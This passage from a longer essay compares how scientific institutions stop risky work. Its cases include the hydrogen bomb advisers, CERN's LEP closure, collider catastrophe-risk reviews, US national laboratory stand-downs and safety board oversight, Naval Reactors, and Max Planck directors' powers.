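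A veto written into law would have made the advisory committee harder to bypass. If each member had held one, a single opponent could have blocked the project until the terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge ran out in the summer of 1952. If a veto had required all nine members to agree, Seaborg, who was in Europe, could have kept the project alive by withholding his agreement. In either case Congress could have changed the law. Many members of the House cheered Truman's announcement, and a poll at about the same time found 73% of the public in favour and 18% against. The same poll found the public almost evenly split on whether to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first, so a veto that allowed a few months for diplomacy might have been popular. It is very unlikely to have survived the outbreak of war in Korea in June 1950.

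The project nearly ended for another reason. By the autumn of 1950, calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that the fuel in the original design would stop burning, and work on the Super almost ceased while Los Alamos prepared a different test. Then in early 1951 Ulam and Teller found a better design, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses the hydrogen fuel. At a meeting in June, Oppenheimer warmly supported it, by Teller's account. He later called the design "technically sweet" and said that in such cases scientists go ahead with the work, and argue about what to do with the result only after they have succeeded. Bethe, who had called the bomb morally wrong and refused to work on it, joined the effort too, mainly because he thought the Soviet Union might now build one first.

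Attempts to postpone the first full test also failed. In 1952 a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer and Bush proposed delaying it to allow time for an agreement to ban such tests, but the proposal found no support in Washington. Truman wanted a short delay, until after the presidential election. He gave up the idea when the Commission's advisers concluded that even a brief postponement would waste too much.

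The committee's lack of formal power therefore explains only a small part of why the project went ahead. The government funding the work wanted the hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union had just tested an atomic bomb, and the bodies that might have refused backed down or lost members. This is good evidence that outside forces matter more than structure. It is less clear evidence against boards in general, because few laboratories will ever face a decision that matters so much to the president, Congress and the military chiefs.

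### What happened to the advisers

Teller thought that Los Alamos was moving too slowly and campaigned for a second weapons laboratory. Oppenheimer opposed the idea, as did Dean, who by then chaired the Commission, but the government opened one at Livermore, California, in 1952. The first full hydrogen test took place a few months later, so the new laboratory was almost certainly not needed for the breakthrough. But its founding ended Los Alamos's monopoly. A director or board that refuses to pursue a project has much less power if the sponsor can pay someone else to do it.

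The bomb's supporters also tried to remove people who had opposed it from advisory roles. In the spring of 1952 the chemists Harold Urey, Kenneth Pitzer and Wendell Latimer wrote to Truman urging him not to reappoint Oppenheimer to the advisory committee. Pitzer complained that Oppenheimer had "dragged the brakes" on the bomb as chairman. Teller told the FBI that he hoped the government would relieve Oppenheimer of all his military advisory work, though he did not accuse him of disloyalty. Truman let the terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge lapse that summer.

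Strauss became chairman of the Commission in July 1953, and the Soviet Union announced its own hydrogen explosion the next month. Strauss soon sent for Oppenheimer's security files. At a hearing in 1954, a lawyer confronted Oppenheimer with the majority annex and asked whether it had opposed only a crash programme. "No. It opposed the program," he answered, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. The Commission withdrew his security clearance and declared him a security risk.

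Less than five years after Oppenheimer gave the government confidential advice it had asked for, it questioned him about that advice at a hearing on his loyalty. Later advisers could take this as a warning against opposing a project, but his opponents had other complaints too. They believed that he had discouraged scientists from joining the project after Truman approved it, and his left-wing past made him an easy target. Rabi, who had signed the harshest part of the 1949 report, succeeded him as the committee's chairman. An adviser who compared the two careers might have concluded that it was safe to object as long as he stopped once he had lost.

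It is hard to measure how many people kept quiet as a result. Strauss evidently expected some to, because when the Fuchs case broke, he told the FBI's director that it would make many physicists "very careful of what they say publicly". If a dissent channel leaves a signed record, the people who use it need some protection, or the record can become evidence against them.

### CERN's divided committees

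CERN's decision in 2000 had much lower stakes. The laboratory planned to close its Large Electron–Positron collider (LEP) that September and install a more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), in the same 27-kilometre ring tunnel. Over the summer, one of LEP's four detectors recorded a few collisions that looked like the Higgs boson, the last undiscovered particle in the standard theory and the one connected with why other particles have mass. CERN kept LEP running until 2 November to gather more data. By then the combined evidence stood at 2.9 standard deviations, below the five that physicists usually want before they claim a discovery.

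The committee responsible for the LEP experiments met the next day. According to CERN's *Minutes of the 56th meeting* (2000), it put the odds that the Higgs was there at about 50/50. If it was, another year of running should bring the evidence to about 5.3 standard deviations, although there was roughly a 20% chance that the particle would be too heavy to confirm in that time. The members thought another year was justified if they considered only LEP and its running costs, but they could not agree to recommend it because of the damage it might do to the LHC project. The committee was hardly neutral, since those in the room included the LHC's project leader, LEP's physics coordinator, and Luciano Maiani, the Director-General it advised.

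| Body | Outcome, November 2000 |
|---|---|
| LEP Experiments Committee | Extension justified on LEP's own merits, but no consensus because of the LHC |
| Research Board | No agreement; an unconfirmed report gave nine votes for, nine against and one abstention |
| Scientific Policy Committee | Split down the middle |
| Director-General and his directorate | Close LEP |
| Committee of Council (the member states) | No consensus to change the plan, so LEP stays closed |

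The New York Times' *Far From Florida, a Cliffhanger Recount in Physics* reported the unconfirmed vote and compared the dispute with the American presidential recount then under way.

"The decision was left to us," Maiani and his research director, Roger Cashmore, recalled in *The dramatic last year of CERN's flagship LEP collider* (2022). Builders were about to break into the LEP tunnel, and stopping them for a year would have cost some 120 million Swiss francs, including penalties to the contractors. Maiani feared that he would end up a year later with evidence that was still inconclusive and a delayed LHC. By 4 November, three days before the committees' consultations ended, he had already written to the chairman of the Scientific Policy Committee that he was "not going to go this way", and the split gave him the authority to act on that decision.

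Many staff objected to how Maiani made the decision to close LEP. The staff association complained that he had done it "on the sly", according to Physics World's *CERN split over collider closure* (2000), and Swissinfo reported that 1,400 people had signed a document challenging the closure. Some of them hoped the member states would reverse the decision, but on 17 November the states' representatives backed Maiani "in the absence of a consensus to change the existing programme", as CERN Courier's *The final curtain falls on LEP* (2001) reports. Maiani still had to enforce the closure. He later recalled learning in January that the main power lines to LEP were still connected, and threatening to go into the tunnel and cut them himself.

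LEP was closed mainly because CERN's existing programme was to close it, and that plan stood whenever the committees deadlocked. If CERN had planned to run the machine until somebody decided otherwise, the same divided committees would probably have kept it running. The contracts with the builders added to the pressure to close LEP, because each month of delay would cost money.

Maiani's judgement turned out well. *Search for the Standard Model Higgs Boson at LEP*, the final analysis, raised the estimated chance that background alone would produce such an excess to about 9%. The LHC found the Higgs in 2012 at a mass beyond LEP's reach. Still, it was not foolish to support another year, since the odds at the time were even.

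Nobody thought that LEP was dangerous. Maiani closed it because of cost and schedule, so this was a technical halt in favour of a better machine, like the switch from the plutonium gun to implosion. The case is good evidence that a divided committee can pass the decision to one person, and that this person can maintain a halt despite loud opposition. It provides no evidence about whether Maiani, or any other director, would have closed a dangerous machine that had no successor.

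### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

Brookhaven National Laboratory faced that kind of question in 1999, shortly before it started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. The legal scholar Eric Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that members of the public asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but mentioned the possibility that collisions might produce strangelets, which are lumps of hypothetical "strange matter". A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract ordinary nuclei, and might convert them into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth.

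This was unlikely because strangelets would have to exist, hold together, carry a negative charge although theory favours a positive one, and be light enough for the collider to make. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to examine this and other disaster scenarios. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" every scenario and that there was no reason to delay the machine. It argued that strangelets were even less likely to form at RHIC than in older, lower-energy machines, which had already run without harm.

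Physicists also looked for evidence that did not depend on theories about strange matter. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon and other bodies for billions of years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, some of those bodies should have been destroyed. In a paper from CERN, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz used this reasoning to set an upper limit on the risk, which they said meant that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years.

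Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected to this use of the word "safe" in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. The limit is less reassuring when converted into expected deaths. Brookhaven expected to run the collider for about ten years. Ten years out of 500 million is a chance of 2 in 100 million, which, with about six billion people alive at the time, allows up to 120 expected deaths, not counting future generations. The same paper gave a weaker limit of five million years, based on more cautious assumptions, which allows up to 12,000. These are upper limits, and the true risk could be zero, but few laboratories would get permission for an experiment if their safety case allowed for 120 expected deaths.

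The limits were also less solid than they looked, because they depend on assumptions about how cosmic rays would produce strangelets, how fast the strangelets would travel and whether they would survive long enough to do damage. Kent argued in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that ordinary scientific standards are too loose for this purpose, because even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming when the error could end the world. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a serious mistake and that, if it does, the experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk is then one in ten billion, even if the argument's own estimate is far lower.

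Johnson reports that Kent found serious errors in both the Brookhaven review and the CERN paper that made the risk look smaller than it was. By then the press had lost interest, and the discovery did not revive it. The Brookhaven reviewers had a good reply on the substance, because their main case was theoretical and did not depend on the cosmic-ray limits. Kent was testing how robust those limits were, and did not claim that the danger was too high. The errors are more worrying as evidence about the review process, because four distinguished physicists had checked the argument and missed mistakes that an outsider later found.

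### Who chose the reviewers

Johnson's later article, *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), criticises letting agencies judge the risks of their own experiments. At Brookhaven, the director picked all four reviewers. A laboratory can fairly reply that most people who understand heavy-ion collisions want to see them happen, so a panel without these people might have been more independent but less competent.

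The CERN paper looks like a partial answer to this problem. Johnson notes that a delay at Brookhaven could have benefited CERN, so its physicists had some reason to find fault with RHIC, and they still concluded that it was safe. But a rival laboratory is a poor judge of a risk that it also intends to take. CERN was planning its own heavy-ion collisions at the LHC, and if its physicists had declared RHIC dangerous, they would have had to explain why their own experiment was not.

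Kent suggested dividing the work between two groups, one making the case for safety and the other playing devil's advocate. This would keep the experts but give some of them a reason to look for flaws. It resembles the red team that Ord recommended for the question of atmospheric ignition.

CERN did not adopt such a system for the LHC. It published safety reports in 2003 and 2008, and both found no danger. CERN's own theorists wrote most of the second report, and the Scientific Policy Committee, the body that had split over LEP, then reviewed it. The 2008 report estimated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. Critics had pointed out that anything a cosmic ray creates would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the planet, while a collider could create a slow black hole that stayed. Physicists answered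 that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole, and that these stars have survived for a very long time.

That is a strong reply, partly because critics forced the physicists to replace a weak comparison with a better one. But the colliders were almost certainly safe, so the reviewers were right to approve them, and their approvals cannot show whether a similar panel would have stopped a dangerous machine. Opponents also sued unsuccessfully to stop the colliders.

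A more serious fault is that Brookhaven did not say beforehand what level of risk would make it delay the collider, so the reviewers had no standard to judge it against. To keep the expected deaths over RHIC's lifetime below one, for example, the chance of catastrophe would have had to be below about one in six billion, some 120 times stricter than the limit that the CERN paper called safe. A sponsor might reasonably choose a different figure, but it would have to do so before the reviewers reported, because a laboratory that has already built its collider will find it easy to call almost any small number acceptable.

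## US national laboratories: directors, contractors and outside safety bodies

American public laboratories have mostly judged their own risks, which is why Brookhaven's director could choose the reviewers for his own collider. Since the 1970s, Congress and the Department of Energy have added inspectors, an independent safety board and formal ways for staff to object. These measures make dangers harder to ignore, but stopping a whole facility still usually takes a decision by the director or the sponsor.

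### One agency for promotion and safety

After 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission owned the nuclear laboratories and was responsible for their safety. In 1954 Congress asked it to encourage a civilian nuclear power industry and to license that industry's reactors. The commissioners who wanted more reactors therefore also decided whether each one was safe enough.

The conflict peaked in the early 1970s over emergency cooling systems, which flood a reactor's core if the normal coolant escapes. Engineers at the Atomic Energy Commission's own laboratories doubted that its rules were strict enough. Alvin Weinberg, who had directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory since 1955, took up their concerns. In his memoir *The First Nuclear Era* (1994), he recalled Chet Holifield, a powerful congressman, telling him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. The Commission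 forced him out in 1973. Safety may not have been the only reason, because Weinberg had also favoured a different type of reactor from the one the Commission was backing. But other directors could see that running a laboratory gave him little protection once he disagreed with its sponsor.

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of civilian reactors, while research and weapons went to another agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Civilian reactors now had a regulator that did not also promote nuclear power, but the Department still supervised safety at its own weapons plants and laboratories. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), the government shielded weapons production from independent oversight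 during the Cold War, and workers and neighbouring communities suffered serious harm.

James Watkins, a retired admiral who had served under Rickover, became Secretary of Energy in 1989. That June, the same month the FBI raided the Rocky Flats plutonium plant, he announced that he would send teams of inspectors to the Department's sites. These "tiger teams" completed 35 assessments by 1992 and listed thousands of deficiencies, but getting them fixed proved harder. A headquarters inspection in 1990 concluded that Brookhaven did not monitor its groundwater adequately. Seven years later, the laboratory found that a reactor pool had been leaking into the groundwater the whole time.

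### What the Safety Board can demand

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party, according to the board's *DNFSB Board*.

The Board can hold hearings, summon witnesses, station inspectors at a site and require the Department to report on a hazard by a set date. It can also send the Secretary of Energy a formal recommendation, which the Secretary must publicly accept or reject. But it cannot license a facility, fine a contractor or order work to stop, and the Department does not have to follow the Board's recommendations, according to the trade publication Exchange Monitor. AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* says that for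 many years the Department never formally rejected one, though accepting a recommendation is much easier than carrying it out.

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, the Board has no vote. It is more useful as a way to bypass the chain of supervisors, because its inspectors can see a problem inside a plutonium building and report it directly to Washington. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposed a board with binding authority for a government AI project, a power Congress withheld from the Board.

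Brookhaven's reactor was not a weapons facility, so the Board had no jurisdiction over it. It has none over medical laboratories either.

### Stopping a task and disputing a decision

Stop-work authority, by contrast, starts with the person doing the job. Under the Department's 2006 worker safety rule, contractors must have procedures that let workers stop when they discover a serious hazard. A worker may also refuse a task that seems to carry an imminent risk of death or serious injury if there is no time to go through the usual channels. Many laboratories go further and let anyone pause any task that looks unsafe.

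The right to stop work in effect gives every worker a veto. A laboratory can tolerate this because a false alarm usually delays work by an hour or a day, whereas a board member's mistaken veto might end a whole programme. The difficulty is getting people to use it. Even with a written right to stop the work, the people in the room might not have interrupted an expert like Slotin.

A disagreement over a design or a safety calculation takes longer to settle. For these the Department set up a dissent channel, which the Department of Energy's *Differing Professional Opinions for Technical Issues* (2011) describes. It was open to federal staff and to employees of contractors, and worked as follows:

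1. The employee first raised the concern with a supervisor or through another established route.
2. If that failed, the employee wrote down the problem, the remedy and the likely harm if nothing changed, and could suggest experts to review it.
3. A manager checked that the concern was technical and within scope. If there was imminent danger, the manager also had to alert the people running the work immediately.
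4. An under secretary named someone to make the final decision, if practicable someone senior to or independent of the manager who had made the disputed one.
5. A panel of experts reviewed the case, and the employee could appeal the decision to the under secretary.

The under secretary could stop work until the dispute was over, and the order banned reprisals. Szilard had no such route for his 1945 petition. But employees could not make submissions anonymously or confidentially, so they had to trust the ban on reprisals. The process also covered only technical questions of environment, safety and health. An engineer could use it to argue that a method of processing plutonium was unsafe, but not that the country didn't need the plutonium.

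### Los Alamos, 2004

On 7 July 2004 staff at Los Alamos reported two classified disks missing, and a week later a laser partly blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. Laboratory officials said that in both cases employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up the incidents. The director, Pete Nanos, was a retired vice admiral. On 15 July he told the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that runs the weapons laboratories, that he intended to stop work across the whole laboratory, and he did so the next day. The fullest account is *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

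The laboratory had warnings before the accident. It recorded 98 reportable incidents in the year to June 2004, up from 81 in fiscal 2002, and in March a mobile crane hit an overhead power line and nearly killed several workers. The NNSA's site manager had already discussed stand-downs of one facility at a time with the laboratory's managers, but they had not agreed on anything. Nanos could therefore have acted earlier and on a smaller scale.

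His halt also left out some of the most dangerous work. Managers sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities, rating 341 as low risk, 25 as moderate and 18 as high. But anything they considered critical to the mission, or to keeping the site safe and secure, could continue under special oversight, so the sponsor's priorities partly decided what stopped even in a halt that looked total. Explosive tests for the nuclear weapons programme went on throughout, while thousands of people with desk jobs stopped work to attend safety reviews.

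Nanos had stopped the laboratory on his own, but he could not restart its moderate and high-risk work alone. Each of these activities needed a self-assessment, a review by a board of laboratory and NNSA managers, and the approval of both Nanos and the site manager. If the two men disagreed, the work now stayed stopped. Almost all low-risk work had resumed by mid-August 2004, and almost all high-risk work by February 2005. Some of the exempted activities did not get approval to run without special oversight until May, ten months after the halt began.

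The reviews found 430 concerns that staff had to correct before restarting and another 3,047 that could wait. The total is a poor measure of how much danger the halt removed, because it combines minor faults with serious ones.

The exact cost of the halt is unknown. The laboratory estimated it at $121 million, and the NNSA put the upper limit at $370 million. The laboratory had not asked staff to record hours spent on the stand-down, so it applied a formula to its payroll. It also left out most administrative costs. The NNSA overstated the cost by counting an entire unit as idle until its last activity had resumed. Programme managers told GAO that almost all the important programmes had caught up by the autumn of 2005, and the weapons programme changed only one major delivery date.

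The Department treated most of the lost time as good management. The contract allowed stand-downs for serious safety concerns, the NNSA had taken part in the key decisions, and its site manager judged the length reasonable. The Department proposed to disallow $14.3 million of the costs, which was between 4% and 12% of the total, depending on which estimate of the total is right. The chairmen of the House committee and subcommittee that investigated supported the halt but objected to taxpayers paying for it, according to *Los Alamos Culture, Management Still a Concern, Witnesses Say*.

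Nanos's own staff were more critical. He had blamed a "cowboy" culture, and many scientists resented being punished for other people's carelessness. In Physics Today in December 2004, Brad Holian, a physicist at the laboratory, argued that its accident record compared well with those of similar institutions. SecurityInfoWatch reported that investigators then concluded the missing disks had never existed. Nanos resigned in May 2005 and took a job at the Defense Department.

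In June 2006, a consortium that included the University of California took over the Los Alamos contract, which the university had previously held alone. GAO later noted that the Department had decided in 2003 to open the contract to competition, so the change was not a penalty for the later halt.

The halt probably did not change the laboratory's safety culture much. GAO counted at least three serious incidents between the start of the stand-down and the autumn of 2005. In one, an employee inhaled fumes while mixing acids and went to hospital, but waited seven weeks to report the incident.

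### The plutonium facility, 2013

Nine years after Nanos's shutdown, another Los Alamos director stopped work for longer in a much smaller part of the laboratory, the plutonium facility PF-4, which makes and tests the cores of nuclear weapons. The facility's main hazard is an accidental nuclear chain reaction, like those that killed Daghlian and Slotin. In 2011 technicians there lined up eight plutonium rods for a photograph, close enough together to risk one. Most of the specialists who calculated safe arrangements of plutonium then left, partly because they felt that managers ignored their advice, according to a 2017 investigation by the Center for Public Integrity.

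The Safety Board's inspectors had been reporting weaknesses in this work for years, so the laboratory, the NNSA and anyone who read the Board's public reports could have known about them. Both the director, Charles McMillan, and the NNSA could stop the work, but it continued until 27 June 2013, when McMillan paused the facility's main operations after further problems emerged in its procedures. Some lower-risk work restarted within months. Other operations stayed shut for more than three years while the laboratory rebuilt its team of specialists and passed a series of readiness reviews.

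The Center for Public Integrity cited an official estimate that idleness at the facility cost up to $1.36 million a day. A full year at that rate would have cost roughly $500 million, but only part of the building stood idle.

McMillan kept his job until he retired at the end of 2017. In 2018 his contractor lost the contract to run the laboratory, mainly after other failures, including a badly packed drum of waste that burst in an underground repository in 2014. McMillan's halt was narrower than Nanos's, and he called it a pause and did not publicly insult his staff. These differences may explain why the two directors fared differently better than the laboratory's structure does, which had hardly changed.

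These two cases are the best support in this section for having a single director. Both men stopped important work on their own authority, and their sponsor did not overrule them. But both acted late, after others had been pointing out the dangers for some time.

### Brookhaven's reactor, 1997

In January 1997 Brookhaven found tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in groundwater near its larger research reactor. Some later samples contained 32 times the federal limit for drinking water. The pool that held the reactor's used fuel had been leaking for as long as 12 years, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (1997). The danger to the public was small, because most of the tritium would decay before it left the site.

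The staff had tested the pool for leaks four times and found none. The pool held 68,000 gallons and was losing six to nine gallons a day, but the staff missed the loss because they had not properly measured how much water evaporated. The laboratory's safety division did not question the tests because it thought highly of the reactor division. Two monitoring wells near the reactor were in the wrong place and showed no leak either.

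In early 1994 an engineer proposed drilling new wells for $15,000 to $30,000. The only reason he could give was "good management practice", and a panel of laboratory and Department officials ranked the proposal too low to fund. That November, junior staff promised the county government that the laboratory would install the wells, but senior managers said they never heard of the promise. A budget cut then delayed the wells again, and the laboratory did not drill them until July 1996.

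Three divisions could have paid for the wells. The reactor division thought the safety division should pay, and the engineering division eventually did. At the Department, several offices shared responsibility for safety at the site and reported through different chains of command. Rickover's remedy of putting one person in charge would probably have got the wells drilled sooner.

The contractor's incentives to focus on safety were also weak. Safety, health and the environment counted for only 7.5% of its performance score in 1996, and the Department had rated the contractor's work in these areas good or excellent in earlier years.

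Operators had shut the reactor down for routine maintenance in December 1996, before news of the leak broke, so halting it meant deciding not to restart it. A restart required money and political consent, and AIP reported that two New York members of Congress, Senator Alfonse D'Amato and Representative Michael Forbes, were instrumental in blocking the money. A later Secretary of Energy, Bill Richardson, closed the reactor permanently in November 1999. If the leak had come to light while the reactor was running, its opponents would have had to win a vote to stop it.

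Federico Peña became Secretary of Energy in March 1997 and less than two months later dismissed Associated Universities, the contractor that had run Brookhaven for 50 years. He blamed its lax monitoring and the loss of the community's trust. According to a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, he dismissed the contractor even though the health risk was small. Physics Today's *Pena Stuns Brookhaven Lab by Firing AUI Managers* called the dismissal a warning to all the Department's laboratories. Peter Bond, Brookhaven's interim director that year, wrote that the dismissal changed the contracts for managing those laboratories.

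It is less clear what the other contractors learned from it. They had a new reason to look for leaks before somebody else found them. But Brookhaven had found this leak through its own wells, so a cynical manager might have concluded that it was safer not to drill any.

### The Fort Detrick laboratory, 2025

The Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick, Maryland, belongs to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and studies viruses such as Ebola under the strictest level of containment. On 29 April 2025 the NIH ordered it to stop all experiments by the end of the day, as WIRED reported. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the NIH, called this a safety stand-down and attributed it to problems among contract staff that had weakened the facility's safety culture. Officials put the director, Connie Schmaljohn, on leave and allowed only essential staff into the facility.

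An unnamed official told Fox News that one contract researcher had cut a hole in another's protective equipment after a personal quarrel, and that Schmaljohn had not reported it promptly. If that is accurate, local management knew of the danger and could have stopped the work, but the work continued until the sponsor stepped in. However, nearly all the public evidence comes from the officials who ordered the halt, and the government was making deep cuts to its health agencies that spring. The department did not say when the halt would end or what it would cost.

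| Halt | Who knew beforehand | Who stopped it | Length | Cost | What happened to those in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 2004 | Laboratory managers and the NNSA | The director | One to ten months, depending on the activity | $121 million to $370 million | The director resigned within a year |
| Los Alamos plutonium facility, 2013 | Its safety specialists, the NNSA and the Safety Board | The director | Months for some work, over three years for the rest | Up to $1.36 million a day | The director stayed until he retired |
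| Brookhaven reactor, 1997 | Nobody knew of the leak; some staff wanted better monitoring | The Department, with pressure from Congress | Permanent | Not known; wells to find the leak cost at most $30,000 | The Department dismissed the contractor |
| Fort Detrick, 2025 | Local management, according to an official | The NIH | Open-ended when announced | Not announced | Officials put the director on leave |

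In three of the four cases, the work continued by default until somebody intervened. In the fourth, the reactor stayed off mainly because it happened to be off already. All four halts were for safety, and nobody involved proposed giving up the weapons programme or research on dangerous viruses.

### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, Rickover's organisation, is the usual counterexample to the idea that safety needs an outside regulator. It designs the Navy's reactors, oversees their construction and operation, and sets their safety rules. In effect it kept the double role that Congress took away from the Atomic Energy Commission. The Safety Board has no authority over it, and the Department's order on differing professional opinions exempted it.

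Rickover ran the programme for more than thirty years. When he left in 1982, President Reagan issued an executive order that preserved its structure, and Congress later wrote it into law. The director serves for eight years, far longer than most officers or political appointees hold a post, and answers to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. In principle this lets the director refuse an unsafe request and still be in office after the person who made it has moved on. Directors can leave early, though, as Admiral John Richardson did in 2015, after about three years, to become head of the Navy.

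The Columbia Accident Investigation Board studied Naval Reactors after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing seven astronauts. Foam had struck the shuttle's wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage, but managers who were worried about the schedule did not pursue them. In its report that August, the board cited Naval Reactors and the Navy's separate programme for preventing submarine sinkings as models. In both, the people who set technical standards were not responsible for getting ships to sea on schedule. At NASA, the shuttle's managers were responsible for the schedule and could also waive safety requirements.

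The board recommended that NASA create an independent, separately funded technical authority that would have to approve every waiver. It also admired how Naval Reactors handled dissent. Managers there encouraged minority opinions, and when nobody offered one, they had to examine the proposal critically themselves. Naval Reactors had also trained more than 5,000 people in the lessons of the 1986 Challenger disaster, though NASA itself had evidently not fully absorbed those lessons.

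By 2003 the Navy had operated reactors for more than 5,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. That record is excellent, but it is too short to show by itself that the Navy meets the standard for civilian plants, where American regulators want the chance of serious core damage to be below about one in 10,000 a year. If the true rate were one accident every 1,700 reactor-years, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 5,000.

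Naval Reactors is also secretive and mostly checks itself, so outsiders have to take much on trust. But GAO inspected its facilities and reported in 1991 that their safety practices were adequate, which is better evidence than Naval Reactors' own assurances.

Arjen Boin and Paul Schulman (2008), in *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture*, doubted that NASA could copy such an organisation. They argued that organisations with outstanding safety records usually run a well-understood technology and will stop work rather than go outside the conditions they understand. NASA was flying a few experimental vehicles that it did not fully understand, on a limited budget and under political pressure to keep launching. Most research laboratories have the same problem, since they exist to do things nobody has done before.

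Los Alamos was a rough test of this. Before Nanos became its director, he had led the Navy command responsible for the submarine safety programme. He expected similar discipline from the laboratory's scientists, who had not chosen a military career, and he lasted little more than two years. One abrasive director is weak evidence, but a new laboratory director usually cannot select and train staff from the start, as Naval Reactors could.

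The Navy's programme also provides little evidence about halting projects. Rickover did abandon sodium-cooled reactors after the submarine Seawolf had trouble with leaks in the 1950s, but he did so for technical reasons and already had a working water-cooled type to replace them. Naval Reactors is a good argument that a single accountable leader can keep routine work safe for decades. It is unclear whether such a leader would give up the mission, because none of Rickover's successors has faced that choice.

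### Oversight in 2025 and 2026

The Safety Board lost its quorum of three on 31 January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, *DNFSB Announces Loss of a Quorum and Leadership Transition*, 2025). The acting chairman, Thomas Summers, finished his term that October, leaving Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027, as the only member (Nuclear News, *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*, 2025). A campaign notice, *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (nuclear-news, 2026), still listed one member in August 2026 and blamed administrations of both parties for the empty seats. In November the Arms Control Association said that the White House had still not nominated enough people to fill them.

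After a year without a quorum, the Board can offer only informal advice, The Spokesman-Review reported. The Board's recommendations never bound the Department, but the Secretary had to answer them publicly, which is not required for informal advice. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes that since 2020 the law has also barred most members from staying on after their terms end. Seats therefore become vacant unless someone is appointed to fill them. A president who dislikes the Board's recommendations can stop them by leaving seats vacant, without overruling the Board or asking Congress to abolish it.

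The Board's staff have continued to inspect. According to Exchange Monitor, Summers delegated some powers to senior officials before he left, including the power to require reports from the Department. That same month, the Board sent the Department a report on safety at the Los Alamos plutonium facility (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). According to a letter from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026), contractors continued nuclear operations during a lapse in government funding while most of the NNSA's federal staff were on furlough. The Board's small staff were among the few federal employees still overseeing the work.

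Inspectors also need access to information. In a letter to Congress in the summer of 2026, the Board's chair said that the Department had denied the Board unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities and operational databases (Neugeboren, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, 2026). In September, a bipartisan committee of New Mexico legislators unanimously approved letters protesting the obstruction and weaker safety requirements (nuclear-news, *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls*, 2026).

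The Department had been rewriting those requirements under its Project Velocity initiative. The Board complained in March 2026 that it could no longer tell which safety standards it would have to review that year, according to trade press reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group. The new directives came out on 13 August. The Department's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) said that they removed outdated and duplicate rules, gave scientists more time for research and kept strong protections for workers and the public. It noted that Congress, GAO and the National Academies had complained for decades that the rules were too complicated. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) counted about 58 revised or cancelled directives, 34 of them in the lab's own contract, and also denied that the changes weakened safety.

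Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray were not convinced and asked the Department's inspector general to investigate. In their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they counted 46 revised directives and four cancelled ones. They feared that the changes would end standard reporting of injuries and incidents and remove formal ways of resolving disputes. They also asked whether the contractors had helped to write the new rules.

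Their worry about disputes has some basis. The contract for Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, lists the order on differing professional opinions as removed on 18 August 2026, along with two orders on reporting accidents and other incidents. The orders on integrated safety management and employee concerns remain, so staff there can still report a danger. But they seem to have lost the right to have a panel of experts review a technical dispute, and to appeal to an under secretary who can stop the work.

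## The Max Planck Society: protected directors and the people under them

American laboratory directors work for contractors that the government can replace. Directors at Germany's Max Planck Society have far more protection, because its founders wanted leading scientists to choose their own research. A Max Planck director can stop an experiment without asking anybody, but other people find it much harder to stop one the director wants to continue, and junior staff may find it hard even to object.

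### An institute for one scientist

The arrangement goes back to Adolf von Harnack, a theologian and the first president of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which the Max Planck Society succeeded. Under the Harnack principle, the Max Planck Society should set up an institute only if it has found an outstanding scientist with an innovative field to lead it, according to the society's *Adolf von Harnack*. The principle also applies to departments within an institute. The society still promises its directors that they can define their own subjects and pick their own staff.

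The Max Planck Society's statutes, *Satzung der Max-Planck-Gesellschaft zur Förderung der Wissenschaften e. V.* (2020), give a director the legal power to decide what the institute studies and in what order, to hire and dismiss staff, and to control the budget unless the Executive Committee has important reasons to intervene. Some institutes instead have a board of directors, which normally decides by majority. But the statutes also protect each director's own research, so the majority may have no power to end a colleague's experiment. An institute with five directors can therefore look as if a committee governs it but work more like five separate laboratories, each with its own director.

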